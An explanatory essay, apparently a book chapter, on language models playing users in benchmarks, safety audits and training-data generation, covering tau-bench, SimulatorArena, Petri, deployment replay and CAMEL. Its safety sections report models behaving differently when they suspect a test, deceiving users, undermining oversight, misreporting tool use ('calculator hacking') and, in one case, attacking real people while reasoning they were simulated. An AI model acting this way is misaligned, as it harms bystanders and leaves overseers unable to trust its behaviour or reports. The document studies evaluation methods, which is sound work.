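The service agent has to identify Davis, find her order and apply the shop's limit of one return or exchange per delivered order. It also has to calculate that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, and tell her both figures. Davis should then choose the return, and the service agent should record it and refund her credit card. When the simulated customer has nothing left to ask, it writes a stop marker and the conversation ends.

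A program then computes the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

Here $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, in which the bottle's return is the only change, and 0 otherwise. $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the service agent's messages contain both "54.04" and "41.64". Nothing else about the conversation affects either value.

This scoring works only if the instructions allow a single correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues ran the tasks many times and rewrote instructions that turned out to be ambiguous. The scoring still misses some mistakes. For example, if a service agent files the return without asking Davis to confirm it, the agent gets full marks despite breaking the shop's rules.

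The simulated customer cost about $0.23 per conversation and could make the same request any number of times. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of solving the same task on all eight of eight attempts was below 25%. This kind of reliability would be hard to measure with people, because they would remember the task.

### What changes with a person in the chat

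A person who takes Davis's place reads the same instructions and talks to the same service agent, and the same program checks the database. But people can misread instructions. If the person forgets to ask for the second amount, or chooses the exchange, the reward can be 0 even if the service agent did nothing wrong.

*Lost in Simulation* gave 18 of the shop tasks to participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant did four tasks, with GPT-4o as the service agent. The researchers removed names and personality cues from the instructions so that people would write as themselves. They then read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers. They blamed the service agent alone for 24.5% and 48.9%, respectively. A developer who looked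 only at simulated failures would therefore spend too much time on the service agent's mistakes and too little on helping confused customers.

The choice of simulator also affects the score. With GPT-4o still as the service agent on all 115 shop tasks, its success rate ranged from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer to 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Each figure is an average of three runs, which varied by about three points, so the gap of nearly nine points is probably real. Sonnet 4.5 may be a more capable customer, or its training data may have included the benchmark's tasks.

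### Calibration error

On the 18 tasks, the service agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants and 50% of the time with simulated customers. The researchers fixed the 50% figure in advance by their choice of tasks. They had run the benchmark five times with a GPT-4o customer and picked three tasks that the agent completed in none of the runs, three that it completed in one, and so on up to five.

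A difference of 5 points in the average sounds harmless, but it can hide larger errors that cancel out. The researchers therefore adapted expected calibration error, a measure that usually shows whether events forecast at, say, 70% really happen 70% of the time. If $s_i$ is the success rate on tasks of difficulty level $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of the human conversations at that level,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \right|$$

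The result for American participants was 15.1, meaning that success rates with people and with simulated customers typically differed by about 15 points. Tasks that always failed in simulation succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Tasks that succeeded in 60% of simulated runs succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

Part of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results from a few trials to become less extreme on repetition. A task that the service agent solves 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row ($0.7^5 \approx 0.17$), which would put it in the 0% group. If the researchers had run the same simulator again, some tasks in that group would have succeeded and some in the 100% group would have failed, so the comparison with people includes this error.

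Regression to the mean explains the results in the middle of the scale less well. The average over all shop tasks with this simulator was about 68%, so tasks at 60% should have risen slightly when repeated, but with people they fell to 39%. However, only three tasks were at that level, and one confusing set of instructions could account for much of the fall.

The small number of runs weakens another of the study's results. When the researchers told the simulated customer to be less polite and reran the tasks, 11 of the 18 moved to a different difficulty level. They concluded that a task's difficulty depends on such details of the prompt. But if a task has a true success rate of 60%, two sets of five runs would produce different numbers of successes about three times in four, even with the same prompt.

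### Whose success the simulation predicts

The researchers also compared white American participants who described their everyday English as mostly Standard American English with Black American participants who described theirs as mostly African American Vernacular English. The service agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with the speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration error was 11.7 for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

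The difference in success remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though that group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Since the groups differed in race as well as dialect, and perhaps in other unmeasured ways, the study can't establish that the wording of the messages caused the failures, but it does give a shop a good reason to check for such a difference. A simulated customer whose results match those of the better-served group wouldn't reveal it.

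Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group the researchers recruited in all four countries.

| Participants | Success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

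Giving the simulated customer a nationality did not reliably reduce calibration error. Adding a typical Indian name and a home in Mumbai to the prompt lowered the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the equivalent prompt for Kenya raised it by 8.6 points.

### 451 people and 31 simulators

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the larger replication. "Sim2real gap" is a robotics term for the difference between results in simulation and in the real world. The team had 451 Americans play the customers across all 165 tasks, with three people for each task and GPT-5.2 as the service agent. Then 31 language models played the same customers.

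Zhou and colleagues compared people and simulators on four dimensions of behaviour:

- **Communication style** includes how long and how polite the messages are.
- **Information** covers how much the customer reveals and how early.
- **Clarification** covers expressions of doubt or certainty, and questions.
- **Reaction to errors** covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach.

Each dimension averages several simple measures, mostly counts of words and patterns. If a measure is $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, its score is

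$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100$$

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained polite expressions, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of about 48.

One customer, Daiki Johnson, wants to return an air purifier. When the service agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing Johnson typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, in the same role, answered in full sentences and volunteered that it didn't remember the order number. It finished the task in three turns and the person took eight. People also reveal things gradually in other settings. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 human conversations about planning trips, meals, gifts and courses of study with 1,856 simulated ones. People more often worked step by step, and the simulated users more often asked for a whole plan at once, except when choosing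 gifts.

Customers who state everything clearly at the start make the service agent's job easier. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, and 77.8% of the time with the most favourable one. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode".

### The User-Sim Index

The User-Sim Index is the average of the four behaviour scores and two others. One of these two shows how closely a model's ratings of the conversations match people's, and the other is 100 minus the calibration error in percentage points. The figures for people come from comparing separate groups of participants with each other.

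| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 26.4 | 30.8 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 50.8 | 56.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 48.9 | 80.0 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 72.7 | 67.4 |
| 100 minus calibration error | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 91.9 | 86.0 |
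| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 60.3 | 62.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators. The index is a fair summary of how closely a simulator resembles people, but a poor guide to choosing one for a benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes very little like a customer and has one of the lowest scores, but the success rates it produced differed from people's by no more than separate groups of people differed from each other. Calibration error also has little effect on the index, so a simulator that put every success rate 12 points too high would lose only 2 points.

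Raising the index by describing human behavior to the simulator is also hard. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. On 50 tasks, polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%, and the calibration error grew from 0.18 to 0.29. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

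### Satisfied customers and correct databases

Participants in this study and GPT-5.1 both rated each conversation. The model rated task success slightly lower than participants did. But its average rating of how human the service agent seemed was higher than theirs by 55% of the length of the scale, and its overall rating by 18%, so its ratings are a poor guide to whether real customers would come back.

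The benchmark's reward was also only weakly related to people's opinions. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0, and judged it a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those with a reward of 1. Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.168. People rated efficiency, smoothness and the other qualities nearly the same whether the reward was 0 or 1.

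Zhou and colleagues correctly conclude that the reward misses much of what users care about, but users' judgments aren't a reliable measure of correctness either. A customer can't see the database, so they may leave happy even though the refund went to the wrong card. A customer whose request the rules forbid may call the conversation a failure even though the service agent was right to refuse. Later audits found that some of the benchmark's answers are also wrong. The shop needs both the database check, to protect its records, and the customers' ratings, to protect its reputation, because it can't infer one from the other.

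### Reconciling the two studies

The success rates with people, 45.2% and 63.6%, come from different tests. *Lost in Simulation* used an older service agent and equal numbers of easy and hard shop tasks, whereas Zhou and colleagues used a newer agent and all the tasks. They also had GPT-5 screen the conversations and discarded those in which participants had played their part badly or answered the survey carelessly. In a check of 51 conversations, the screening rejected 15, but a researcher thought six of those were fine. Human customers caused most of the failures in *Lost in Simulation*'s tests with people, so this screening probably raised the success rate with people, and the difference between real and simulated customers may be larger than Zhou and colleagues report.

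The two studies seem to contradict each other on the hardest tasks, where *Lost in Simulation* found higher success rates with people than with simulated customers. Regression to the mean could explain much of that result. Zhou and colleagues sorted their tasks by average success across all the simulators, which gives a steadier measure of difficulty than five runs of one model.

The two studies also seem to disagree about length because an average hides how people mix very short replies with long explanations. In *Lost in Simulation*, simulated customers averaged 13.4 words per message and Americans averaged between 12 and 13. Zhou and colleagues found that 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

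### Why a chat simulator makes a poor customer

UserLM-8B scored 62.0, below GPT-4o's 71.2, even though it was trained on WildChat conversations to write as a user. WildChat users have no script, so UserLM practised pursuing loosely described aims and got little training in following instructions like "if only one is possible, take the one that saves more". Playing Mei Davis correctly is largely a matter of following such detailed instructions, so the lack of instruction tuning that helped UserLM sound less like an assistant is a handicap here.

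Its mistakes fit this explanation. UserLM sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Its messages contained an average of 4.8 order numbers and similar identifiers, compared with 2.6 in people's messages. The service agent succeeded less often with UserLM, and with the three other simulators trained to act like users or seem human, than with people. Zhou and colleagues think this happened because the simulators followed instructions poorly, not because they were more realistically difficult users.

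Later evidence supports them. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) reused 483 of the human conversations, in which the service agent had succeeded 61% of the time. When UserLM played the user, the agent's success rate differed from that figure by 39 points. The difference was 21 points with an ordinary Llama assistant of the same size and 9 points with GPT-5.4 Mini, both without a persona. Yet on one measure of naturalness, UserLM's messages scored higher than those of any other simulator of its size.

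Personas that made simulated customers sound more human often made success rates match those with real people less closely. Kantharuban and Mueller developed a method that turns recorded conversations into written instructions about a user's habits. It reduced the error from 21 points to 12 when Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite played the customer, but made no real difference with GPT-5.4 Mini and increased the error with Llama. Because sounding human doesn't guarantee a realistic result, developers have to compare success rates directly.

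### Paid people playing customers

The people in both replications were also playing roles. None of them had bought the air purifier or would lose money if the refund went wrong. They had the order details beside the chat window and were paid for finishing, so they had less reason than a real customer to get angry or give up. They could also misread the description of what their character wanted, such as whether Mei Davis wanted to return the bottle, which is a mistake real customers can't make.

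The human figures could therefore be higher or lower than the success rates a shop would see with its own customers. The replications show only that people and language models perform the same script differently, and that the difference changes the benchmark's score.

### A better result in tutoring and writing

In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) gave people goals closer to their own. The 107 online workers chose a maths problem they found challenging, or something to write, such as an email or a blog post. They held 909 conversations with nine assistants and rated each assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played these users, and a separate copy read the simulated conversations and rated the assistants.

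The researchers tried the simulator with and without a profile of the user. A full profile covered what the person knew or wanted, plus more than 25 habits, such as how often they asked for clarification. The researchers compared the ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of ratings put everything in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. They gave most weight to 27 groups of conversations, one for each combination of an assistant with a difficulty level or document type. The table shows the best profile for each task.

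| Ratings compared | Tutoring, no profile | Tutoring, profile | Writing, no profile | Writing, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Dou and colleagues conclude that simulators with profiles are a practical alternative to human evaluation. The simulators cost about 10 cents per conversation, compared with $5.33 to $6.50 for a person. In tutoring, the best profile described only how the student interacted. A profile that described only writing style barely helped, which suggests that realistic habits of asking and answering matter more than realistic typing errors.

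The results support the weaker conclusion that the simulator can probably identify a bad assistant but not the best of several good ones, which is the choice developers more often face. The correlations for single conversations are low, partly because people also disagree with each other. When two people wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, they gave different ratings in 78.5% of cases. Even the simulator with a profile ranked the nine writing assistants poorly, but seven of them had average human ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, so there was hardly any order to recover.

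The profiles also came from the same conversations that the simulator was supposed to reproduce. GPT-4o read what a student had written and noted which concepts the student struggled with. This information isn't available for a new user. The researchers then used their best simulators to rank 18 assistants, with GPT-5 first, but no people checked that ranking.

These results don't conflict with the τ-bench replications. As in simulated survey experiments, an error that affects every tutor equally doesn't change which tutor scores highest, but an error in measuring a success rate makes the reported figure wrong by the same amount.

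### Testing the simulators' tests

By late 2026, several teams were checking the simulated user separately from the assistant. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores whether simulated customers in τ-bench tasks keep to their instructions. In one example, the customer gives a phone number before the service agent asks for it, which removes a step the task was meant to test. The most common failure of this kind hardly affects the service agent's reward, so a developer who looks only at the reward won't notice it.

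*AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark in which an AI agent has to ask its user for missing information, reports better results. Reviewers read 312 simulated replies and found only four wrong ones. The agent's score still rose from 39.2 to 44.5 when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1 as the simulated user. No real users took part, so the reviewers were judging what a person would plausibly say.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, by a different team (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), reports the most thorough check. The team sabotaged a simulator in ten ways, for example by changing the user's goal, telling it to approve broken work, or making it favour one agent. They then applied three published sets of measures for judging simulators, including SimulatorArena's. Each set detected only five or six of the ten faults, and none detected the favouritism, which could lead a developer to choose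 the wrong product. The combined scores were even higher for simulators that approved broken work.

The team's measures detected all ten faults, but the researchers had designed those measures in response to these gaps. Small amounts of contamination remained hard to find. When a tenth of the relevant conversations showed favouritism, their best measure distinguished clean sets from contaminated ones only slightly better than chance (it scored 0.55, where guessing would score 0.5).

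Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also compared six simulators using 351 sessions in which people had worked with AI agents on their own projects, such as web apps and games, rather than playing a role. The simulator from SimulatorArena came closest to matching the ranking of agents based on the real users' reactions. A developer choosing between agents would therefore prefer it, even though a simulator that the team had built was better at reproducing the users' behaviour.

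## Safety tests in which a model plays the user

Safety testers have a language model play the user because they can't always test with real users. Paid participants can pretend to return a water bottle, but testers also need to know how an assistant treats someone having a manic episode, and it would be irresponsible to try an untested model on people in that state. People who want help with a crime are also unlikely to volunteer for a study.

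They also need a lot of conversations. If an assistant does something harmful in one conversation out of 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Dou and colleagues spent $5.33 to $6.50 on each human conversation, so 3,000 would cost $16,000 to $19,500 for one version of one model.

### How Petri runs a test

Anthropic launched Petri, an open-source tool for such tests, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs makes the current version, *Inspect Petri*, in collaboration with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests new models.

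A test begins with a seed, a short description in plain language of the situation to try. The current version has more than 170 seeds, including one named "manic_episode_sycophancy", and testers can write their own. In an invented example, the shop that sold Ruth her lamp might write: "A customer asks whether a recalled lamp is safe. The shop's instructions discourage any mention of the recall. See whether the assistant lies."

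A model called the auditor reads the seed and makes a plan. It invents a customer, say Ruth, and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions the shop would give the assistant. Then it sends Ruth's first message to the target, the model under test. If the target looks up the lamp in the shop's database, the auditor makes up the result, because there is no database. The auditor reads each reply before it writes Ruth's next message, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.

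Finally, a judge model scores the whole transcript on several dimensions, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Anthropic says that Petri runs many seeds in parallel and that the scores help researchers find the transcripts worth reading.

At the launch, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 leading models and found cases of deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. Petri is good at finding such cases, but it isn't designed to measure how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, because the auditor looks for trouble and adapts to the target's replies. A target that lies in 5 of 100 test conversations about the recalled lamp won't necessarily lie to 5% of the shop's customers.

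The results could also depend on which models play the auditor and the judge. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic checked for this by using both an older model and Mythos Preview itself in these roles. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos Preview favoured itself.

### When the model suspects a test

If the model being tested recognises that a conversation is staged, it may behave differently, and the test then reveals little about how it treats real users. Simulated users may reveal the test because they write longer and more polite messages than real ones. The plot can also raise suspicion, for instance if a recall notice arrives just when the assistant has a reason to hide it. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment tests,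 which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A Chinese news account of the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), attributes the figure to a single pre-release test but doesn't identify the test or what led the model to consider this.

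The institute's other alignment tests suggest that the user's messages may not have been the cue. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants inside an AI company and checked whether they sabotaged safety research. Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* describes later tests that used Petri within Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and gave the model a chance to undermine its task quietly. In such a test, the files, the tools or the convenient opportunity for sabotage could each make the model suspicious. To find out whether the user's messages do, a tester would have to replace them with a real person's and change nothing else.

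So the 96% is evidence that Mythos 5.2 often considers whether it is in a test, but not that simulated users cause this. The model can also consider the possibility without believing it or acting on it.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether models act on the belief that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the company reviewed transcripts of its automated audits. An investigator with tools for reading the target model's internal activity examined each transcript, and a judge model scored the result. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the judge concluded that the target had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier Claude models were between 32% and 36%.

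The post criticizes Anthropic for publishing little or nothing about how these choices differed from the ones the model would otherwise have made. This is a serious gap, since the audits make Mythos 5.2 look safer than it is if suspecting a test made it more honest, and more dangerous than it is if thinking nobody could get hurt made it more reckless.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and take real people for simulated ones. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had no part in the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in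 situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model that excuses an attack this way in a test could do the same in real use. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. If the target suspected a test and told Ruth the truth about her lamp, the shop still doesn't know what the target would tell a real customer.

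### Making the staging more realistic

A staged conversation can be more convincing if the auditor makes up less of it. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview working computer tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions could do no damage. Some tests included copies of Anthropic's own code and began with sessions from actual users. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that, in about 29% of transcripts, the model still privately considered whether it was being tested. Without the same figure for the older, invented tools, it's hard to know how much the working ones helped.

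Another option is a realism filter, a model that checks the auditor's messages and sends unconvincing ones back for rewriting before the target sees them. This could catch an implausible file name or a suspiciously neat story. However, the filter only checks whether messages look real to a model, which is the believability standard again. A filter that rates tidy, polite messages as realistic would accept the simulated Ruth's messages.

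The clearest measurement of an improvement in realism comes from work on simulated tools. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. A newer model, GPT-5.5, continued from a point in each session. GPT-5.4 simulated the results of GPT-5.5's commands, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test was meant to predict.

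A separate copy of GPT-5.4 then saw the real and simulated continuations in random order and had to pick the real one. With the basic tool simulator, it wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator more to work with:

- the original session, so that a repeated command could get the same result;
- the code as it had stood at the time, in which it could run many commands for real;
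- a database of past commands and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

With all four, the simulated continuation passed for the real one 49.5% of the time, and 50% would mean that the judge was guessing.

This is a big improvement, but GPT-5.4 both simulated the surroundings and tried to detect the simulation, and a stronger model might notice things it missed. The experiment shows how to make a test's surroundings more convincing, but because the user's messages in these sessions were real, it doesn't show whether a simulated user can be made equally convincing.

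### Replaying real conversations

Testers can reuse real user messages instead of simulating them. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Bridging private deployment evidence and public AI evaluation*, argue that prompts written for tests can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests, and that records of actual use can complement them. Williams and colleagues developed a way to use such records to forecast how a new model will behave.

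Suppose Ruth sent six messages to the shop's old assistant. The program picks one at random, say the third, keeps the conversation through that message and deletes the rest. The new assistant writes the next reply, and the replay stops there, so there is no need to know how Ruth would have responded.

Models then check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing prohibited sexual content or deceiving the user about what a tool did. The share of replies with each problem is the forecast for the new model. After the release, the researchers apply the same checks to real conversations with it to see how far off the forecast was. The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Identifying information had been removed, and the users had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

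To see whether replays look like tests, the researchers asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to classify each of the model's conversations as real use or a test. They also measured how often GPT-5.2's reasoning in those conversations mentioned an alignment test, and how often it discussed how the model was being overseen or graded.

| Conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning discusses oversight or grading |
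|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (a coding benchmark) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The model took the replays for tests about as often as it took real conversations for tests. The real conversations it got wrong were mostly from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. It often recognised the traditional tests by their format, such as an exam question or a request for a file called solution.py. None of these conversations came from Petri, so the table doesn't show how easily models recognise an auditor playing a user.

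The table also shows how much a recognition rate depends on the method. GPT-5.2 identified nearly every scheming test when asked, but mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. AISI's 96% therefore can't be compared with Anthropic's 43% or 29% to rank models.

GPT-5.2 continued its own old conversations in this comparison. When a developer tests a new model, the earlier replies come from its predecessor, and the new model might notice that it didn't write them. Clauday reports that AISI has begun to measure whether models recognise text they didn't write, which would also be a useful check on replays.

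### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. They looked at kinds of prohibited content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Replay correctly predicted whether the content would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. However, a developer can't know before a release which kinds of content will change that much.

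For GPT-5.4, the researchers also compared replay with the simplest forecast, that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not better overall. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was closer in 8 of 11 cases. So replay is mainly useful for warning of changes, and adds little when a new model behaves much like the last.

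Replay badly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. To separate the effect of the software from that of the older conversations, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. They estimated that a perfect copy of the product would have kept the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

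The method did better at discovering calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. An automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before that model's release. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in those releases, so they can't say how many others such a search would miss.

Outsiders are limited in what they can check because only the developer has the most useful conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the forecasts with 100,000 WildChat conversations per model. The predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside researcher could use WildChat for a rough estimate, despite its age.

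Replay is also poor at finding rare, severe failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. If a new model can do things its predecessor couldn't, old conversations may not contain the situations in which it would fail. For these cases, testers still need to write the scenario themselves, and often to simulate the user as well.

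## Training data from conversations between models

Developers also use conversations between models to train assistants. A shop that wants its assistant to handle returns may have few records of real customers returning things, or no permission to use them. It can instead have one model play the customers and another play the assistant, then train its own assistant on the transcripts.

The shop first chooses the roles and a task, such as a customer who wants to return a broken lamp. The two models then take turns, each prompted with its own instructions and the conversation so far. A program, a person or another model discards the conversations that went wrong, and the shop fine-tunes its assistant on the rest. Unlike UserLM, which learned to write the user's messages, this assistant learns to write the replies, including any bad ones the filter missed.

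Most of the research that established the method dates from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now obsolete, but developers still make data this way.

### A stock trader and a programmer

*CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human user with a second copy of gpt-3.5-turbo. A person supplies only two roles and a rough idea. In the paper's main example, the user is a stock trader, the assistant is a Python programmer, and the idea is a program that trades shares. Another prompt turns this idea into a specific task, which is to write a program that monitors social media for comments about a stock and trades according to whether they are positive. The trader then gives instructions, such as to install the necessary libraries, and the programmer responds to each with a solution.

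The two role prompts nearly mirror each other. The programmer's prompt includes the lines "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" and requires every reply to start with "Solution:" and end with "Next request." The trader has to give one instruction at a time in a fixed format and output a special marker once the task is complete.

These rules are a response to four ways in which the conversations went wrong:

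- The roles reversed, with the assistant giving instructions and the user following them.
- The assistant repeated the instruction instead of carrying it out.
- The assistant promised to do something ("I will...") and didn't do it.
- The two models thanked each other or said goodbye endlessly, sometimes even while noting that they were stuck in a loop.

The program ends a conversation if the assistant gives an instruction, if the user gives none for three rounds, or after 40 messages. The 40-message limit controls the cost, because the model processes all the earlier messages before writing each new one. If each message is 100 tokens long, the model processes a total of 19,000 tokens of earlier messages over a 20-message conversation and 78,000 over a 40-message one.

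Li and colleagues had the model list 50 roles for the assistant, 50 for the user and ten tasks for each pair, which gave 25,000 conversations. For 100 of the tasks, GPT-4 condensed the conversation into one solution. People comparing it with a direct answer from gpt-3.5-turbo preferred the solution from the conversation in 76.3% of 453 votes and the direct answer in 10.4%. This probably overstates the benefit of conversation, because GPT-4, a stronger model, had rewritten only the solutions from the conversations.

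The evidence that the data are good for training is weaker. Li and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small open model, on the conversations, and GPT-4 rated its answers better than the original model's on 14 of 20 similar tasks. After they also trained it on code, maths and science data, GPT-4 rated its answers better on all 120 test tasks. But the original model had no instruction tuning, so almost any set of instructions and answers would have helped. The maths and science data were also single questions with answers, not conversations.

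CAMEL prompts its simulated user to give instructions and not ask questions. Li and colleagues also advise against having the assistant ask questions, because this can lead the two to swap roles. These rules keep the transcripts orderly, but an assistant trained on them gets little practice in asking users for information it needs, such as an order number.

### A hundred agents and their neighbours

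In *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society* (2024), Liu, Yang and colleagues used simulated interactions to teach a model which answers are socially acceptable. They built three societies, each with 100 agents on a 10-by-10 grid. Each society used a different OpenAI model. They gave the agents 9,662 controversial questions, such as how to steal from a cash register without getting caught.

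An agent first searches its memory for the most similar question it has answered. If the match is close enough, the old answer goes into the prompt to keep the agent's opinions consistent. The agent drafts a new answer and sends it to some other agents, who rate it from 1 to 7 and explain their ratings. It then revises the draft and stores the revision in its memory. Observer agents, which have no memory, rate both the draft and the revision.

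The researchers turned these records into 169,000 training examples of three kinds. Some contain several answers to one question, with their ratings. Others teach the model to write the feedback. In the rest, the prompt includes a bad answer, and the model learns to criticise it and write a better one.

When the model trains on rated answers, it sees four at a time. If $r_i$ is an answer's rating and $J_i$ is its loss, which is lower the more probable the model finds the answer, training minimises

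$$J_{\text{best}} + \lambda \sum_{i \neq \text{best}} \max\bigl(J_{\text{best}} - J_i + (r_{\text{best}} - r_i)M,\ 0\bigr)$$

where $M$ is a constant and $\lambda$ is 0.2. The term before the sum makes the best answer more probable. The sum adds a penalty unless each worse answer is less probable by a sufficient margin, which grows with the difference in ratings. If the best answer has a rating of 7, the margin for an answer rated 2 is five times the margin for one rated 6.

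People then rated the trained models' answers from 1 to 10. Some questions were ordinary, and others had a bad answer attached to imitate an attempt to trick the model.

| Model | Ordinary questions | With a bad answer attached |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, the starting point | 5.49 | 2.52 |
| Trained only to imitate good answers | 6.31 | 3.49 |
| Trained on ratings and feedback | 6.56 | 6.59 |
| Trained on all three kinds of example | 7.35 | 8.23 |
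| ChatGPT, for comparison | 7.72 | 8.43 |

This is better evidence than CAMEL's because people judged the trained models. The high score in the last column is partly due to practice, since the training examples with a bad answer in the prompt have nearly the same format as the test.

The simulated society contributed less than the paper's title suggests. On ordinary questions, the model scored 7.35 when Liu and colleagues trained it on data from the full society and 7.22 when they used data from a single agent. Most of the improvement on these questions therefore came from having a stronger model's answers to learn from, and discussion among the agents added a little. The difference was larger on a test with toxic prompts, where the model scored 10.6 before this training, 11.5 with one agent's data and 13.7 with the full society's. The researchers did not check whether the agents' feedback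 resembled what real neighbours would say, and they acknowledge that such simulations may mostly reflect mainstream values.

### Training on the conversations a judge prefers

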